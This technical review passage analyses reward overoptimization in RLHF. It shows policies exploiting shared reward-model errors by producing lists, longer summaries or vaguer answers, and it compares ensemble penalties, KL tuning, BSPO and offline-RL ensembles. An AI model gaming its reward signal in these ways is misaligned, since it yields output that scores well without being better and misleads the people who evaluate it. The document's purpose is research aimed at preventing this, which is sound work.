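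Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to compare responses from policies that used the 3-billion-parameter reward models. In best-of-n, ensembles did significantly better than single models on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but not on the assistant task. The advantage of ensembles over single models is therefore more consistent than that of diverse ensembles over similar ones.

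Under PPO, overoptimization was also more apparent with PaLM 2 as the judge than with T5-XXL, and win rates fell at high KL. The scores at low β in the tables are therefore probably too high. Most of the large ensemble gains occur at low β, so if β were tuned with PaLM 2 as the judge, the best β might be higher and the gain smaller. For example, at β = 0.05, the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble with the conservative rule leads the single model by only 0.14 on the assistant task, compared with 0.37 when each uses its best β.

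### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways the trained policies differed sharply from both the reference policy and the preference data. They used 770-million-parameter reward models and compared the mean of a pretrain ensemble with its individual members.

On the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training with the ensemble at β = 0.05, about 50% of responses were lists. On TL;DR at β = 0.01, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

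T5-XXL did not penalize the longer summaries. It gave the ensemble's policy at β = 0.01 a score of 2.037, the highest in that ensemble's sweep. Some of the gains in the tables may therefore come from length. On XSum/NLI, ensembles improved little on single models, and the type of ensemble hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that all the reward models led to the same simple strategy of writing short summaries, which would leave little error for averaging to cancel.

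The case of lists is less clear. Only three of the five members, used alone, produced policies whose outputs were about 50% lists, so the members may have differed somewhat in how much they rewarded lists. The experiment averaged the members' rewards, so it does not show whether a conservative rule would have produced fewer lists.

When members share a preference, their disagreement is small compared with the reward that preference adds. Suppose five members raise a summary's score by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every 100 extra characters, although the extra text adds nothing. With 500 extra characters, the mean rises by 5 points and the standard deviation is only 0.32. The mean minus standard deviation still rises by 4.68, the minimum by 4.5, and UWO with λ = 0.5 by 4.95. If the summaries differ only in length, subtracting one standard deviation has the same effect as raising β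 by 7%. Removing the incentive would require subtracting about 16 standard deviations, which would also suppress many good responses on which the members disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the low disagreement by arguing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They cite *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* for this, but one experiment in that paper suggests a more specific explanation. Networks trained to recognize handwritten digits disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Unfamiliar input raised disagreement except where it had a feature that every network had learned to treat in the same way. A very long summary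 may be such an exception, because its length is unusual but every ensemble member has learned to score longer summaries higher.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can reveal an error that all members fully share. Each member's score is true quality plus error, r_i = q + e_i. Adding any amount h(x, y) to the quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores, and therefore the disagreement, unchanged. Five members that correctly reward length and five that all overrate it can therefore produce identical scores, and any rule that uses only those scores must treat both ensembles identically.

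Adding more members of the same kind also can't reduce the variance of the mean error below C, the variance of the shared part. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This follows from the formula K/(1 + 0.21·(K − 1)), where K is the number of judges. Under that formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

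Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by all members. Their method for bounding the true shared error combines two independent measures, but it gave no useful bound with 80 math problems. They estimate that a precise bound would need about 100,000 pairs of responses.

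Shared errors often come from the preference data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained a reward model on data with no lists and found that it preferred the list version of a response in 51% of test pairs. Adding examples in which the list version won, at 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. Training ensemble members with different seeds would not remove such a bias, because every member would learn from the same examples.

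Using different pretrained models may not remove it either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models built on Llama and Gemma but trained on the same preference data. When a rewritten response was vaguer or had more jargon, the reward models on average disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. For lists, they disagreed in only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. So part of the rise in list-format answers may reflect what annotators want, though they probably don't want lists in half of all responses.

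Members trained on different preference data could disagree about some of these features. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested six open preference models, which chose the list version in 50% to 93.5% of pairs, depending on the model. A conservative rule could penalize some of this disagreement in an ensemble of these models. But five of the six chose the version with bold text in at least 77.5% of pairs, so the ensemble would still reward a policy for using more bold text.

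## Ensemble penalties against other regularizers

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. trained policies against single reward models at several values of the KL coefficient β, so readers can compare each ensemble with a single model at its best β. Most later studies used only one value of β, and some do not report it. These later studies show that an ensemble penalty can stop overoptimization in a given training run, but they seldom show whether a larger β would have stopped it too.

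### Results at one KL coefficient

Zhai and colleagues penalized the ensemble's standard deviation as well as KL, using ensembles of five low-rank adapters. For Reddit summaries, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters and the reward model 350 million, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabeled the preference data. For question answering, both the policy and the reward model had 7 billion parameters and learned from human preferences. The gold model for this task had only 3 billion parameters, which they justify by its larger training set.

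On the summarization task, training on the ensemble mean led to clear overoptimization, and adding the penalty eliminated it in runs with four seeds. The penalized ensemble also beat standard RLHF with a single reward model on both tasks, and on summarization it reached a higher gold reward at a smaller KL.

A larger β can also produce more gold reward at a smaller KL, so that result alone is not clear evidence for the ensemble penalty. Once a run has passed the peak of its gold reward, anything that limits how far the policy moves lowers the KL and raises the gold reward. Zhai and colleagues show no sweep of β, and their main text gives neither the KL coefficient nor the weight on the standard deviation.

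They also implemented the KL penalty in an unusual way, adding a separate loss term, β₁ times the average of (log(π/π_ref))², instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. This makes equal coefficients hard to compare. With the sampled responses held fixed, the average gradient of the squared log-ratio is twice the gradient of the KL divergence, so a coefficient of β₁ in this term restrains the policy as much as β = 2β₁ in the standard objective. If the baseline kept its KL penalty in the reward at the same coefficient, the ensemble run had twice the baseline's KL penalty in addition to the ensemble penalty.

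Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is weak where it matters. Suppose π_ref gives a bad response once in a million times and the current policy gives it once in ten million. The term −β·log(π/π_ref) is then a bonus of 2.3β, so if the reward model overrates the response, PPO will make it more common. But as the response becomes more common, the bonus turns into a penalty, which reaches 6.9β when the policy gives the response once in a thousand times. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on β and the size of the reward model's error, so the argument supports a larger β as much as it supports an ensemble.

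*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai et al.) tested WCO, UWO and a KL penalty in the same experiment, as baselines for its own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). BSPO discourages the policy from using tokens that would be implausible in the reward model's training data. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and the proxy reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled the 30,000 training pairs. Each ensemble had four members that differed only in their seeds.

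Most of the baselines overoptimized at all three proxy sizes, and BSPO reached the highest gold reward. The paper's hyperparameter tables list neither the KL coefficient nor UWO's λ. One experiment varies the KL coefficient, but it compares the KL penalty only with BSPO. Gold reward under the KL penalty rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point, whereas BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger KL. The experiment leaves out the ensembles, so it doesn't show whether they beat a KL penalty with a well-chosen coefficient.

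Constrained PPO, another baseline, resembles a tuned KL penalty. Dai and colleagues first ran PPO without a KL penalty several times to find the proxy reward at which the gold reward starts to fall. Constrained PPO then looks for the policy with the smallest KL that reaches this proxy reward. That policy has the form π_ref·exp(r/β) for some β, so at convergence the method would be equivalent to a KL penalty tuned with the help of the gold model. In practice, training was unstable. The proxy reward stayed near its target while the gold reward kept changing, so the runs apparently had not settled on the policy with the smallest KL.

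PPO without a KL penalty also appears to have been a weak baseline. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, had a win rate of 62% against PPO but only 26% against BSPO.

### How much the members could disagree

The value of a disagreement penalty depends on how the ensemble members differ, so Zhai and colleagues added a training term to make the members' adapters less alike. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to the shared network's weights. The term stacks the members' A matrices and favors a high ratio of nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). If five members each had a single row in A, the ratio would be 1 for identical rows and √5, about 2.2, for rows of equal length at right angles to each other.

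The term makes the adapters' weights differ, though not necessarily their predictions. For the small reward model, the ensembles with and without it both got 69.7% of held-out comparisons right. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0%. A single model with all its weights fine-tuned reached 68.5%. The ensemble's lead over standard RLHF in question answering therefore comes partly from a more accurate mean reward, separate from any effect of penalizing disagreement.

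*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) uses five scoring heads on one shared 8-billion-parameter network. Each head is trained on a different fifth of the data, which should make the heads differ more than changing the seed does. However, the heads learn from the preference labels only through an ordinary reward model, which is trained first and gives a probability p that the preferred response in each pair is better. Each head then learns to give the preferred response a score of α·(p − 1/2), where α is a fixed scale. (The paper prints the same target for the rejected response, which would teach the heads no preference, so that target must be meant to have the opposite sign.) Any error in the first model's probabilities therefore becomes part of every head's target, and splitting the data among the heads does not remove it.

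Each head also outputs a standard deviation σ. During training, it draws its score from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and this standard deviation. Yan and colleagues take σ as a measure of the head's confidence, and for each response they use the head with the smallest σ as the nominal reward, their best single estimate. Their argument is that training reduces σ. But averaged over the random draw, the squared error is

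(μ − t)² + σ²,

where t is the target. The best σ is zero for every response, whether μ is close to the target or far from it. A small σ might still show that a head has trained on many similar responses, but the loss does not tie it to the size of the head's error.

Dai and colleagues varied only the seed within their ensembles, which seems to have hurt UWO. Its responses grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under PPO without a penalty, while responses under WCO and under PPO with a KL penalty stayed shorter. All four ensemble members may have rewarded length alike, but a very small λ would have led to the same outcome, and the two explanations can't be told apart without knowing λ.

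### Whether the minimum does more than shrink the rewards

Yan and colleagues wanted a rule less strict than the minimum. They maximize

w·E[r_nominal] + (1 − w)·min_i E[r_i],

where w is a mixing weight (which they call λ) and the minimum runs over the five heads. As written, this picks the least favorable head for the whole policy, which is milder than WCO. The experiments seem to take the lowest score for each response instead, so w = 0 is WCO and w = 1 is the nominal reward.

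They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO at six values of w and tested it on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding, without a gold reward model. The table gives the average percentage score on the 15 benchmarks scored between 0 and 1. The starting model averages 62.8%.

| PPO steps | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
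| 800 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

After 800 steps, every rule that uses the minimum beats the nominal reward, by up to 1.1 points. The pure minimum does as well as any mixture by then, although Yan and colleagues prefer a mixture because they expect the pure minimum to be too conservative. The mixtures with w = 0.4 and 0.6 are ahead only at 200 steps.

The runs may also differ in how far they moved the policy. After 200 steps with the nominal reward, the policy scored the same as the starting model on five of the 16 benchmarks and within 0.4 points of it on the other accuracy benchmarks, so it had probably hardly changed. Since the main experiments vary w but not β, some of the difference in results may come from the amount of optimization, which a different β or learning rate would also change. Benchmark accuracy is also an indirect measure of overoptimization, because the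 reward models learned which responses people prefer, not how to solve math problems.

Yan and colleagues also trained policies on the minimum, the mean and the maximum of the heads' scores. The minimum did better than the maximum on 12 benchmarks and worse on three. The mean fell between them, and its results tended to decline late in training. The mixture with w = 0.6 outperformed the mean on most benchmarks where PPO made much difference. Like the ablation by Zhai and colleagues, these results are evidence that conservatism helps beyond averaging, but neither study swept β. When Eisenstein and colleagues gave each rule its best β, conservatism added almost nothing on average.

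Yan and colleagues' explanation for the minimum's stability would apply equally to a larger β. They point out that taking the minimum narrows the range of the rewards and so brings training closer to training with a constant reward, where the KL penalty eventually returns the policy to its starting point. To test this, they replaced every head's score with standard normal noise and ran PPO for 200 steps. Benchmark scores fell least with a constant reward and most with a single random reward, with the minimum of the random rewards in between.

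The lowest of five such scores has a standard deviation of 0.67, so taking the minimum reduces the noise by a third. Raising β by half in the standard objective would have nearly the same effect. The mean of the five scores has a standard deviation of 0.45, so if safety depended on a narrow range, averaging should be safer than taking the minimum.

Dai and colleagues tested WCO with GPT-4o as the judge in place of a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on existing preference data. The table gives the win rates of policies from two points in training against the starting model.

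| Method | 79 steps | 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

WCO prevented most of the decline seen under PPO, but after 158 steps its policy was barely better than the starting model. This test did not include a KL penalty with a large β, which would also keep the win rate near 50%. BSPO's steady gain shows that the reward model still contained useful information that WCO did not use.

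WCO was also sensitive to the amount of data. When Dai and colleagues repeated their gold-model experiment with 20,000 training pairs from another dataset, the proxy was less accurate, and both PPO and WCO overoptimized earlier. This fits Aouad and colleagues' finding that less preference data justifies less KL. Taking the minimum of several ensemble members still requires choosing how far to optimize.

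### Measuring unfamiliarity without an ensemble

BSPO directly estimates whether a response resembles the reward model's training data, rather than inferring this from ensemble disagreement. The reward model keeps its next-token output layer and learns both to score the responses in its training data and to predict their tokens. If the policy produces a token that this layer gives a probability below 0.0001, PPO's value function assigns the continuation a value of −15, which is meant to be lower than any real response could have. All other tokens keep their ordinary values. Unlike a KL penalty, BSPO therefore does not penalize the policy for making a plausible response much more common than it was under π_ref.

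Dai and colleagues tested whether implausible tokens identify responses that the reward model can't evaluate. They paired responses generated during PPO with the starting model's responses and measured how often the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the run, for responses with only plausible tokens, and on 58% to 62% for responses with at least one implausible token. The share of responses with implausible tokens grew during training.

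They also prove that, under idealized conditions, BSPO converges to the policy with the highest learned reward among those that use only plausible tokens. The proof does not cover errors in that reward on familiar responses, where the proxy still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. Because BSPO tests each token separately, it can also pass a response that is implausible as a whole. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.001 each would all pass, although the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰.

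BSPO still needs tuning, but its results were not very sensitive to the threshold. Values of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ all worked, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed improvement. Changing the penalty value from −15 to as high as −10 or as low as −25 also had little effect. Unlike λ, these settings do not depend on the size of ensemble disagreement.

For best-of-n, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize responses that seem unfamiliar, as measured by prediction error. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The network should make larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward. This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Yu, Wu and Block object to methods that limit how far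 the distribution of chosen responses may drift, such as a chi-squared penalty, because these treat all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to overrate them.

Their policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the true reward was whether its final answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on answers to school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark and tested it on GSM8K, harder math (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n for each method and then at n = 512.

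| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

At n = 512, adding the penalty to the reward model raises accuracy by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 9.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. When each method uses its best n, the gains shrink to 3.3 and 1.2 points. Most of the improvement at n = 512 therefore comes from comparing with a baseline whose n is far too large, though the penalty makes the choice of n matter less.

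On two of the three benchmarks, the penalty works better without the reward model, when it just picks the response whose features look most typical. A model's typical answer to a reasoning problem is often its most reliable one, which is also why majority voting among sampled answers works. Part of the gain may therefore come from favoring common answers rather than from detecting where the reward model is wrong. But the choice of features matters. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 reached only 74.9% at the best weight, compared with 81.0%.

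Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear problem, the penalty's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √log n, though they acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Their main comparison shows that pessimism can help best-of-n, but it includes no ensemble, so it doesn't test whether one predictor works better or worse than the disagreement among several reward models.

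### A conservative starting policy

The starting policy can also be trained to be conservative before reinforcement learning begins. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more conservative starting policy leads to more overoptimization. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by DPO at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version further on GSM8K problems against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and tracked how many answers were correct.

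The paper measures damage as the area between the proxy reward and true reward curves, counting only where the proxy reward is higher. This area was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, so the policy concentrates on a narrow set of responses about which the reward models disagree more. With fewer ways to improve its answers, they say, the policy soon learns to exploit responses that only some of the reward models overrate.

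Their data do not support the first step. The entropy of the policy's output, a measure of how varied it is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three values of β. During later training, entropy rose slightly for the most conservative policy and fell slightly for the least conservative one, the opposite of what they expected. In the proof sketch, they argue that the entropy of π_ref·exp(r/β) does not fall as β rises, but the proposition they are trying to prove is that entropy does not rise. Ensemble disagreement did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, although the responses of the more conservative policies were closer to the reward models' training data.

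The measure of damage is also fragile because it divides each reward by the absolute value it had at the start of training, so a proxy reward that starts near zero produces enormous numbers. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, yet this run counts as the least damaged because the measure ignores negative values. The gap was usually negative in the experiment. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as the proxy overestimating true performance, but by their definition it means the proxy reward had fallen relative to the true one.

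With only three values of β, a perfect ordering is weak evidence. Three numbers in random order are in increasing order one time in six, so the result can't reach the significance level of 0.05 that the paper claims. The paper fits a power law with three parameters to the three points, which leaves no data to test it. The value of β also set the strength of the KL penalty in later training, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the starting policy from that of the penalty.

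A conservative start could still cause problems in some settings, but this experiment is too small and its measure too unreliable to show that it does. The experiment also didn't test WCO or UWO, since all three runs used the mean of the reward models.

### Which advantages remain against a tuned baseline

The table collects the comparisons of conservative rules with other regularizers. It omits studies, such as Montero and colleagues', that combine scores for different objectives instead of several estimates of a single objective.

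| Study | Conservative rule | Was the KL baseline swept? | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | WCO and UWO, five members | Yes | About 3 points of win rate for UWO over the mean, each at its best β |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Mean minus standard deviation, five members | Yes | Less than 0.02 points of reward over the mean for pretrain ensembles, on average |
| Banerjee and colleagues | UWO, ten members | Yes, as a limit on how far the policy moves | Almost none at λ = 0.1 |
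| Zhang and colleagues (AdvPO) | Worst case for the whole policy, one reward model | No, β = 0.05 only | Unknown |
| Zhai and colleagues | Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, five adapters | No | Unknown; better than the mean at one setting |
| Dai and colleagues | WCO and UWO, four members | Only against BSPO | Unknown |
| Yan and colleagues | Mixture of nominal and lowest reward, five heads | No | Unknown; up to 1.1 points of accuracy over the nominal reward |
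| Yu and colleagues | Prediction error, no ensemble | No KL penalty, but n varied | 0.8 to 3.3 points of accuracy at the best n |
| Sahoo and colleagues | None, mean of three members | β varied together with the starting policy | Not tested |

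## The cost of tuning and the comparison with offline reinforcement learning

An ensemble rule that only matched a well-tuned KL penalty could still be worth using if it were easier to tune. Coste and colleagues suggest it might be, because WCO has no weight to set and UWO worked with most values of λ. But both rules worked best alongside a small KL penalty, so their settings have to be chosen in addition to β.

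### Counting settings and training runs

A single reward model with a KL penalty has one setting to tune, β. WCO adds the number of ensemble members, K, and UWO adds both K and λ. Under PPO, each combination of settings needs its own training run. With 7-billion-parameter models and eight A100 GPUs, Zhang and colleagues needed about one day to train a reward model and two days for a PPO run. The table applies these times to a search over five values of β, four of λ, and ensembles of three, four and five members. The smaller ensembles reuse members of the largest.

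| Method | Reward models | PPO runs | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| WCO, five members | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| WCO, three ensemble sizes | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| UWO, five members | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| UWO, three ensemble sizes | 5 | 60 | 125 |

With K fixed at five, WCO takes only four days longer than the single model. Most of the time UWO takes is spent searching over λ, so it would be much faster if λ didn't need tuning.

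These figures exclude the extra scoring during PPO. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a training step takes about six. Suppose the policy and the reward models are the same size, and PPO trains four times on each batch of responses, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. With one reward model, the total is then about 30 operations per parameter for each token. This covers generating the response, computing its probability under π_ref, scoring it and training on it. Scoring with five models raises the total to 38, an increase of 27%. If PPO trains only once on each batch, the total rises from 12 to 20, or by 67%.

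Memory can be a harder limit. At 16 bits per weight, one 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes and an ensemble of five takes 70. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call ensembles impractical for large models. Low-rank adapters save most of the memory, but each adapter still has to score every response. AdvPO avoids both problems because it needs only one reward model and a matrix computed before training.

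Tuning takes much less compute for best-of-n. Once every member has scored the candidates, one can try any λ or K on the stored scores without generating or scoring anything again. The remaining work is judging the responses that each new setting selects.

### What the sweeps of λ and K show

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and about as well as ensembles of five in most cases. They conclude that four or five members are likely to work best and expect diminishing returns beyond that.

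The leveling off is more abrupt than averaging would explain. If F is the variance from the fine-tuning seed, a fourth member reduces its contribution to the mean from F/3 to F/4, and a fifth reduces it to F/5. The fifth member should therefore help about 60% as much as the fourth. Chance may explain the rest, since most of the PPO results come from one training seed and one set of five reward models. Adding members that share the same pretrained model also doesn't reduce the errors that come from that model, so a plateau at five does not mean that five are enough to detect bad responses.

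They report that most reasonable values of λ worked well, for ensembles of several sizes and with or without label noise, and that λ may not need tuning. This could be because the penalty is robust to the choice of λ, or because it made little difference in the first place. UWO with λ = 0 is the mean, and in PPO with noisy labels the mean's win rate was already within 3 points of UWO's when each used its best β. When the win rate at λ = 0 is that close to its peak, it will vary little over a wide range of λ.

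All of these runs also used reward models trained in the same way on the same kind of data, so the scale of the scores hardly changed. The best λ depends on the units of the reward, so a value that works in these runs may fail elsewhere. With the same λ, Montero and colleagues' variance penalty did well for a 7-billion-parameter policy but did worse than the plain mean for a 3-billion-parameter one. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulated bandits, λ = 1 was much riskier than λ = 0.1.

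The scale of the rewards can change within a run. Zhang and colleagues started from a PPO implementation that divides rewards by their running standard deviation. They removed the division because the standard deviation kept growing, which shrank the rewards and slowed training. With UWO, the effect of such a division depends on whether it happens before or after aggregation. Dividing the aggregated reward by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s, provided the KL penalty is left unchanged. Dividing each member's score by s before aggregation does the same and also divides the effective λ by s. Two groups could therefore report the same λ and β but train with different effective penalties.

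### Choosing a setting without a gold reward

Without a gold model, the proxy reward is a poor guide for choosing β or λ. Tuning on it gives too small a β, and usually a λ of zero, because the ensemble mean is usually highest without a penalty.

Zhang and colleagues chose AdvPO's penalty weight without a gold model. They tried four values, kept those for which the uncertainty of the policy's responses stabilized late in training, and picked the one with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts. The stability condition prevents the weakest penalty from being chosen automatically. But it works only if the uncertainty estimate rises when responses get worse, so it would not rule out a policy that exploits an error shared by the whole ensemble.

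The alternative is to have people compare responses from each trained policy with those of a fixed opponent. Jiang and Xie give the standard bound for estimating an error rate from n independent examples, and it applies equally to a win rate. For m settings with n comparisons each, all m estimates are within

√(log(2m/δ)/(2n))

of the true win rates with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the estimates should be accurate to 3 points, about the size of UWO's lead over the mean, with 95% probability. Five values of β then take about 2,900 comparisons each, or 15,000 in total. Twenty combinations of β and λ take about 3,700 each, or 74,000. The bound is cautious, and fewer comparisons would often do, but the cost still grows slightly faster than the number of settings.

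With too few comparisons, the method with more settings gets an unfair advantage. If all settings are equally good and each measured score has Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the best of five settings will score 1.16s above its true value on average, and the best of twenty will score 1.87s above. UWO, with twenty settings, would then appear to beat a single reward model with five by about 0.7s. Measuring each method's chosen setting again with new prompts and new training runs removes this advantage.

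Reweighting old comparisons does not remove the need for new ones. Importance sampling estimates a new policy's value from an old policy's responses by weighting each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Jiang and Xie note that industry uses this method for one-step decisions, but that its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. RLHF usually treats a response as a single action, but the response's probability is still the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. A few responses with huge weights would then determine the estimate.

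### Ensembles in offline reinforcement learning

For several years, researchers in offline reinforcement learning have compared ensembles with simple penalties. Their standard benchmark, D4RL, consists mostly of simulated robot tasks, so they can run a trained policy in the simulator and measure its true reward. A random policy scores 0, and an expert policy trained with unlimited access to the simulator scores 100.

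Many of these methods learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. The policy then moves toward actions with high estimates, which may be too high for actions that the data do not contain. SAC-N, one of two methods in An and colleagues' paper, trains N Q-networks and uses their lowest estimate. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, each network learns to predict

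r + γ·min_j Q_j(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, a′ the policy's next action, and γ a discount on future reward. SAC-N applies no explicit penalty for leaving the data. On 18 datasets from three walking and hopping robots, it averaged about 84, compared with 73.7 for CQL, the previous best method, which lowers the estimates for all unfamiliar actions.

An and colleagues also measured disagreement between the Q-networks during training, using the gap between their mean and minimum estimates. The gap was much larger for random actions than for actions in the data, as it should be. SAC-N's policy moved further from the data than CQL's, so the ensemble allowed some actions that a general penalty discouraged.

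The main drawback was the size of the ensemble. The hopping robot needed 200 to 500 networks, and An and colleagues explain why. Suppose all networks agree on the value of an action a in the data. If the policy moves a small distance k from a in the direction w, the variance of the estimates is approximately

k²·Var(⟨w, ∇Q_j⟩),

where ∇Q_j is the slope of network j's estimate at a. If the slopes along w are nearly equal, the policy can move that way with almost no penalty. Their second method, EDAC, adds a training term that makes the slopes differ. It scored slightly higher, 85.2, with fewer than 50 networks on the same robot. Zhai and colleagues' diversity term for reward models differs in that it acts on the adapters' weights, which need not change how the predictions vary. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing a large ensemble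 for stable performance.

In SAC-N and EDAC, all networks learn from the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. In their analysis of very wide networks, the uncertainty about one action is a weighted combination of the uncertainty about later actions, and some weights can be negative. With shared targets, the penalty applies these weights to the standard deviations. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3 and the weights are 1 and −0.5, the penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which rewards uncertainty. If each network learns from its own target, the penalty is the standard deviation of the combined error, which cannot be negative. In this example, it is 1.8 if the errors are independent. Ghasemipour and colleagues found such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 simulations of small random problems with shared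 targets.

MSG keeps the networks fully independent and trains the policy on the mean minus the standard deviation. In the MSG experiments, ensembles that approximate separate networks with less compute were competitive on simpler tasks but failed on harder ones. Adapter ensembles of reward models save compute in a similar way, and they also did worse than separate models in comparisons with AdvPO.

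### A simple penalty with better training

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, is the closest counterpart to the KL penalty. The policy maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) − w·(π(s) − a)²,

where a is the action in the data and w is the weight of the penalty. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a stronger version called ReBRAC. It adds a second penalty to the target of the Q-function, with its own weight, and adopts several training choices from recent work, such as deeper networks and layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network.

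The table gives average scores for both methods and for four ensembles. RORL is a version of SAC-N that smooths the Q-functions. The maze tasks involve steering a four-legged robot, and the hand tasks include moving a pen and opening a door. The hand averages for EDAC and RORL are based on the sums of their scores on the individual datasets.

| Tasks | TD3+BC, tuned | ReBRAC | SAC-N | EDAC | RORL | MSG |
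|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ensemble | none | none | 500 | 50 | 20 | 64 |
| Locomotion, 18 datasets | 70.3 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 85.2 | – | – |
| Locomotion, 15 datasets | 66.8 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 85.7 | – |
| Mazes, 6 datasets | 28.7 | 76.8 | – | – | 65.2 | 80.5 |
| Robot hand, 8 datasets without expert data | 18.0 | 25.5 | – | 17.6 | 9.6 | – |

ReBRAC came within 4 points of EDAC on locomotion and of MSG on the mazes, and it beat both ensembles on the robot hand. SAC-N and EDAC scored zero on the medium and large mazes. MSG did well on locomotion with four networks but needed 64 for its maze results.

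Tuning the penalty weight explains only part of ReBRAC's improvement over TD3+BC. Averaged over all tasks, TD3+BC scored 52.2 with its original settings and 58.3 after tuning, while ReBRAC scored 72.2. The penalty on the policy for leaving the data was essential, since removing it lowered ReBRAC's score to 11.4. The details of training mattered more than having separate weights for the two penalties. Removing layer normalization alone lowered the score to 38.0, while using the same weight for both penalties lowered it only to 71.6.

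The ensembles lacked some of these improvements. EDAC already used deeper networks but not layer normalization or larger batches, and the ensemble scores come from earlier papers with different tuning procedures. ReBRAC therefore shows that a simple penalty can come close to the published ensembles, but not that it would match an equally improved ensemble.

EDAC's remaining lead on locomotion was largest, at 7.7 points, on data recorded while a policy was still learning. It also led by 4.6 points on expert data, but trailed slightly on data recorded over the whole training of an expert. These results only partly fit the idea that ensembles help most when the data come from poor policies, where staying close to the recorded behavior hurts performance. On the hardest maze dataset, MSG scored 71.3 and ReBRAC 54.4, although ReBRAC's scores had a standard deviation of 25 between seeds.

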